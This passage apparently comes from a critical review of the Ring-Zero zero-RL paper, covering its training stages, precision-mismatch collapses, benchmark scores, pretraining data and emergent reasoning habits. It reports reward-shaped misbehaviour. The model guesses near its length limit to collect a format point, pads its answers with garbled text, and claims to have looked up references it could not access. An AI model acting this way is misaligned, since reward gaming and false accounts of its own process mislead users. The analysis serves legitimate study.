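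| 2 | Fine-tuning the base model on shortened traces from stage 1 | Remove padding and make training stable again |
| 3 | More reinforcement learning | Raise accuracy without making answers longer |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning at three length limits | Let users choose how long the model reasons |

Only the first stage is zero RL in the strict sense, because the second is supervised fine-tuning, although the model wrote the demonstrations itself.

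The first stage closely follows R1-Zero. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem and earns one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. Tang and colleagues first limited each attempt to about 4,000 tokens, then doubled the limit every 800 updates until it reached 64,000. After 2,800 updates they switched to harder problems.

Ring-Zero also changes how training treats rare tokens, because a base model seldom writes the words that begin a long derivation. If such a token has a probability of 1% and the clipping limit is 20%, GRPO stops reinforcing it at 1.2% until the model writes new attempts. Ring-Zero instead caps the token's weight in the update at 5 but never ignores it. In tests on the smaller model, this method learned faster than GRPO but was more likely to become unstable.

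When the format rule covered only the tags around the reasoning, the model added endless garbled text after its answer. Its attempts quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers fixed this by giving credit only to attempts that stopped properly after the answer.

By the end of the first stage, the traces were long and repetitive. For the second stage, the researchers had the model attempt each question several times, kept the shortest correct trace, and prompted the model to cut redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened traces. This method resembles STaR but also favors shorter traces.

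The third stage divided each answer's contribution by its length to stop answers from growing, and dropped the KL penalty so that the model could explore more freely.

The fourth stage sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own length limit and prompt. On AIME 2026, the resulting model scored 68.8% in its shortest mode, 90.8% in the middle one and 91.4% in the longest. Across all tests, the longest mode used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the middle one. The fourth stage reduced accuracy somewhat, since the model had previously scored 93.2% with the same extended length limit. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very long training examples and interference between the three modes.

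### How rounding errors ended training

Large reinforcement learning runs usually use two programs, one to generate attempts quickly and the other to calculate the updates. Both use the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token, but they round numbers differently. A language model converts internal scores into probabilities by exponentiation, which magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 in a score changes a token's odds by about 10%, and an error of 1 changes them by a factor of 2.7.

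In Tang and colleagues' baseline, the probability ratio $\rho$ used figures from the generating program only, so it missed the disagreement. Their cure was to take the numerator from the program that does the training:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generate}}(\text{token})}$$

If the training program gives a token a probability of 1.3% and the generating program gives it 1.0%, the token is sampled less often than it would be at the training program's probability. Weighting the token by 1.3, the ratio of the two probabilities, corrects for this.

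Without this correction, the 104-billion-parameter model's training collapsed within about 800 updates. The two programs' probabilities drifted apart, the model's output lost all variety, and the reward crashed. The IcePop method delayed the collapse until about update 2,700. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) credits IcePop with solving the same problem in Ring-1T, an earlier trillion-parameter reasoning model. IcePop may not have been enough here because Ring-Zero's emphasis on rare tokens magnifies the disagreement between the two programs' probabilities.

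Even with the corrected ratio, training collapsed without the KL penalty, although the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's. The researchers also used more precise arithmetic in the two parts of the network that involve exponentiation. Fine-tuning on shorter traces brought the two programs closer again, which helps explain why the third stage did not need the penalty.

A large run can therefore fail from causes unrelated to reasoning, so such a collapse is poor evidence about the limits of zero RL.

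### Scores after each stage

The table includes three of the eight frontier models that Tang and colleagues used for comparison. HMMT is a student contest run by Harvard and MIT, and IMOAnswerBench contains Olympiad-style problems with short answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, stage 1 | 71.2% | 65.3% | 50.3% | – |
| 104B, distilled | 86.2% | 78.0% | 62.6% | – |
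| 1T, stage 1 | 89.1% | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| 1T, stage 2 | 92.3% | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| 1T, stage 3 | 93.5% | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | – | 89.8% | 72.7% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

After the third stage, the trillion-parameter model was 5.8 points behind GPT-5.5 on AIME 2026 but more than 18 points behind on the other two tests. Several frontier models had nearly perfect AIME scores, so AIME could no longer distinguish them well. Tang and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, call their results competitive, which is fair for AIME but generous for the harder problems.

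Leaked questions are less of a concern for AIME 2026 than for older contests. The contest took place in February 2026, and the European Open Source AI Index lists the Ling-2.5 models as released that same month, so pretraining had probably ended by then. But reinforcement learning came later, and the Ring-Zero paper does not identify the source of the problems used in it.

### What the larger model gained

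The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 updates, while the smaller model was at about 71% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues describe this as better sample efficiency, meaning that the larger model learned more from each update. It was not necessarily more efficient in computation, because it uses 63 billion parameters per token and the smaller model uses 7.4 billion. If their traces were equally long, the larger model's 3,600 updates took about six times as much computation as the smaller model's 5,200.

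The researchers also report that the gap between the models widens on harder tests, but their scores support this only in part. The first-stage gap was 17.9 points on AIME 2024 and 21.5 on the February 2025 HMMT, but only 15.9 on the February 2026 HMMT, where both models scored lowest.

The 104-billion-parameter model came within 7 points of R1-Zero on AIME 2024 while using a fifth as many parameters per token. Better pretraining data may have made up for its smaller size. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that zero RL needs an enormous model therefore does not follow from the results.

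After distillation on traces from the first-stage expert, the smaller base model scored 78.0% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% after its own reinforcement learning. This closed about two thirds of the gap to the trillion-parameter model on AIME 2026, and distillation closed more than four fifths of it on AIME 2024. The smaller model evidently had the capacity for most of the larger one's skill but had not learned it through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek got a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the teacher in that experiment came from a different model family.

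Ring-Zero's traces were also useful for training models outside the Ling family. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.4% after training on 100,000 of them, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's version, which was trained on 800,000 examples. About a quarter of DeepSeek's examples did not teach reasoning, so the difference in efficiency is smaller than eight to one.

### What the Ling base models had read

Tang and colleagues write that their base model "lacks initial reasoning capabilities". Ant's reports on the Ling family make this hard to accept.

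*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the previous generation, Ling 2.0. Ant first trained these models on 20 trillion tokens, raising the share of mathematics and code from 32% to 46% halfway through. It then extended the length of text they could handle and trained them on another 600 billion tokens that included more worked-out reasoning. The stated purpose was to "pre-activate" the models' ability to reason before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

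Ant compared versions of the base models with and without the added reasoning text:

| Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0, AIME 2025 | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0, LiveCodeBench | 13.7% | 34.5% |
| Ling-flash-2.0, MATH | 66.3% | 79.5% |
| Ling-1T, MATH | 67.4% | 82.8% |
| Ling-1T, MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 86.0% |

The added text hardly changed Ling-1T's knowledge, but it greatly improved mathematical reasoning. Ling-mini, the smallest of the three models, solved more than 40% of the problems in an AIME contest before any reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek's much larger base model had started at 15.6% on the previous year's contest. According to the report, the advantage persisted through later training.

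Ring-Zero started from Ling 2.5, so its link to Ling 2.0 is indirect. The model card *Ling-2.5-1T* describes an upgrade of the Ling 2.0 design through "incremental training", followed by training on 9 trillion more tokens. For the sibling model, *Ling-2.6-1T-base* explicitly names Ling-2.0-1T-base as the starting point and lists that model's scores, which match Ant's results for the version with reasoning text. Ling 2.5 most likely started from the same version.

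It is unclear how much of the 84.2% on AIME 2026 came from the first stage and how much came from abilities the base model already had. Ant has not disclosed the pretraining data for Ling 2.5, according to the European Open Source AI Index, and the Ring-Zero paper's results table has no row for the base models before reinforcement learning.

Other developers have gone further in the same direction. According to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), every phase of pretraining and mid-training for ZAYA1-8B included long reasoning traces, which made up most of the mid-training data.

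R1-Zero scores lower but remains the cleaner test of reinforcement learning without demonstrations because, by its own account, DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text to the base model's training data.

### Does Ring-Zero confirm the bitter lesson?

Tang and colleagues present their results as strong support for Sutton's bitter lesson. Their most relevant evidence is that the trillion-parameter model structured its reasoning and checked its work without a reward designed for that purpose, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model needed one.

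This is the pattern Sutton described, in which scale replaces something researchers had built in by hand. But the paper gives no details of the extra reward, reports no measurements of either habit with and without it, and compares only two models.

People designed much of the rest of the pipeline, including the four stages, the schedule of length limits, the switch to harder problems and the rule for shortening traces. They also judged which problems were worth training on. Tang and colleagues found that 67.6% of the problems they examined could be solved within 4,000 tokens, and argue that developers should leave out most easy problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves.

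Later in training, another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, judged whether answers were correct, because simple rules could not recognise every valid form of an answer. DeepSeek had avoided neural judges because models learn to exploit them. The risk is smaller here, since the judge only compared each answer with a reference answer. But this setup still relies on reference answers and on a judge trained on human text.

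Nothing in this design specifies how to solve a problem, so it is compatible with a modest version of the bitter lesson. Sutton objected mainly to building in knowledge about the task, and a length schedule contains little of that. A better test would compare this pipeline with one that starts from carefully designed demonstrations, using the same trillion-parameter model and amount of computation, but Tang and colleagues did not run one.

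Ant also uses more elaborate training for its main products. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with several specialised methods, including preference training and distillation from the shortest correct answers. Those models also have to use tools and follow instructions, so this does not prove that simple methods fail in mathematics.

The biggest problem for the claim comes from the Ring-Zero paper itself, which calls pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". Tang and colleagues write that if a concept or proof technique is missing from the pretraining data, reinforcement learning cannot invent it. They never tested this by changing the pretraining data, and AlphaGo Zero shows that it isn't true of all reinforcement learning. But if they are right about language models, more computation spent on reinforcement learning can only bring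 out what human writing has supplied, which is close to Sutton's own complaint about these models.

### Habits from people and habits from the reward

Tang and colleagues report five behaviours that the trillion-parameter model developed without being told to: human-like remarks, structured formatting, parallel reasoning, self-verification and what they call context anxiety. They give examples of each but do not count how often it occurred before or after training. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed no model or dataset linked to the paper, which would have made it hard for others to count the behaviours.

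The model's human-like remarks are the clearest example of a habit taken from people. It wrote that it "might have a brain fart", decided to "wing it", and headed one section "Genius Idea". The researchers suggest that this language came from internet forums and other informal writing in the pretraining data. Slang is not rewarded by itself, but training reinforces it along with the rest of a successful attempt. The model's praise for its own ideas is no guide to their quality. The "Genius Idea" was to clear a 100 × 100 chessboard by flipping only its first row and first column, which leaves 9,801 squares untouched.

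Some of this slang might still be useful. "Brain fart" introduces a moment of doubt, as "wait" does, and training could reinforce that doubt without changing the wording people used.

Context anxiety is the clearest case of a habit shaped by the reward. The model sometimes stopped reasoning and guessed as an attempt approached what seemed to be its length limit. An attempt that ran out of space received no reward, whereas a finished answer received the format point even if it was wrong. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts end in a wrong but properly formatted answer and the other is cut off. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.26, while the unfinished attempt gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −3.87. Training then makes guessing more likely even though none of the attempts solved the problem.

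In the printed example, the model had to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. It cited "the time I've invested" as an excuse and guessed 20. The correct answer is 110, because each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines, and one of the 10 vertical lines that do not meet that horizontal line on the diagonal. The reward explains why making such an excuse benefited the model.

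Researchers have used the same name for related behaviour in other models. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that models which gave up early had overestimated the number of tokens they needed by about 24%, while those that went ahead had underestimated it by 19%. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that some models shorten their working text long before they run out of space. Without an instruction to wait, Kimi typically shortened it after using 29% of its allowance, and Claude Opus after 16%. Anxiety about length therefore also occurs outside zero RL, though its cause may differ between models.

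The other three behaviours probably come from both sources. Numbered steps are common in textbooks and chatbot answers, and Ant's mathematics data for Ling 2.0 included machine-written questions with step-by-step solutions. The prompt also included an instruction to "reason step by step". Reinforcement learning may have made this existing format more common because it helped the model keep track of long solutions.

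A tidy format does not guarantee sound reasoning either. An unnamed language model rated Ring-Zero's traces easier to follow than those of four other models, but one of the traces that Tang and colleagues print as examples of clarity contains an error. The stated rule is to put groups of numbers that appear in more sets first. The trace counts six sets for one group and four for another, then puts the second group first. The final answer, 499, does not follow from the stated rule, but it is correct, so a reward for correct answers would not penalise the error.

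The example of parallel reasoning is also less convincing than its description. According to the paper, the model compares several approaches and settles on an answer only when independent lines of evidence agree. In the example problem, a bride takes a step towards the church for each of 10 red roses and a step back for each of 10 white ones. The model's first passage requires her to get 10 steps ahead to enter, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. A later passage uses a formula for getting at least one step ahead and gives the answer 10/11. The printed passages answer two different questions, so they do not show two methods agreeing.

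Self-verification has the most obvious benefit, because finding an error can turn a failed attempt into a successful one. In one example, the model calculates the volume of liquid in a tank by integration and gets the same result from a standard formula, which is a real check. But it introduces the formula with "Looking up similar problems", and in the triangle problem it says it "found a reference". The paper doesn't describe any search tool the model could have used. The model probably learned these phrases from text by people who had looked something up, and repeated them without looking anything up itself.

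One way to test where a habit came from is to count how often it appears in the base model. Kou and colleagues did this for the word "wait" and found that zero RL seldom introduces it, with one exception. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After zero RL, it used the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than 100 times as often, mostly to begin a correction. Training can therefore turn an extremely rare expression into a regular one.

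Another test is to change the reward so that wrong answers get no reward at all. If the format point causes the guessing near the limit, that guessing should become less common, while slang should hardly change.
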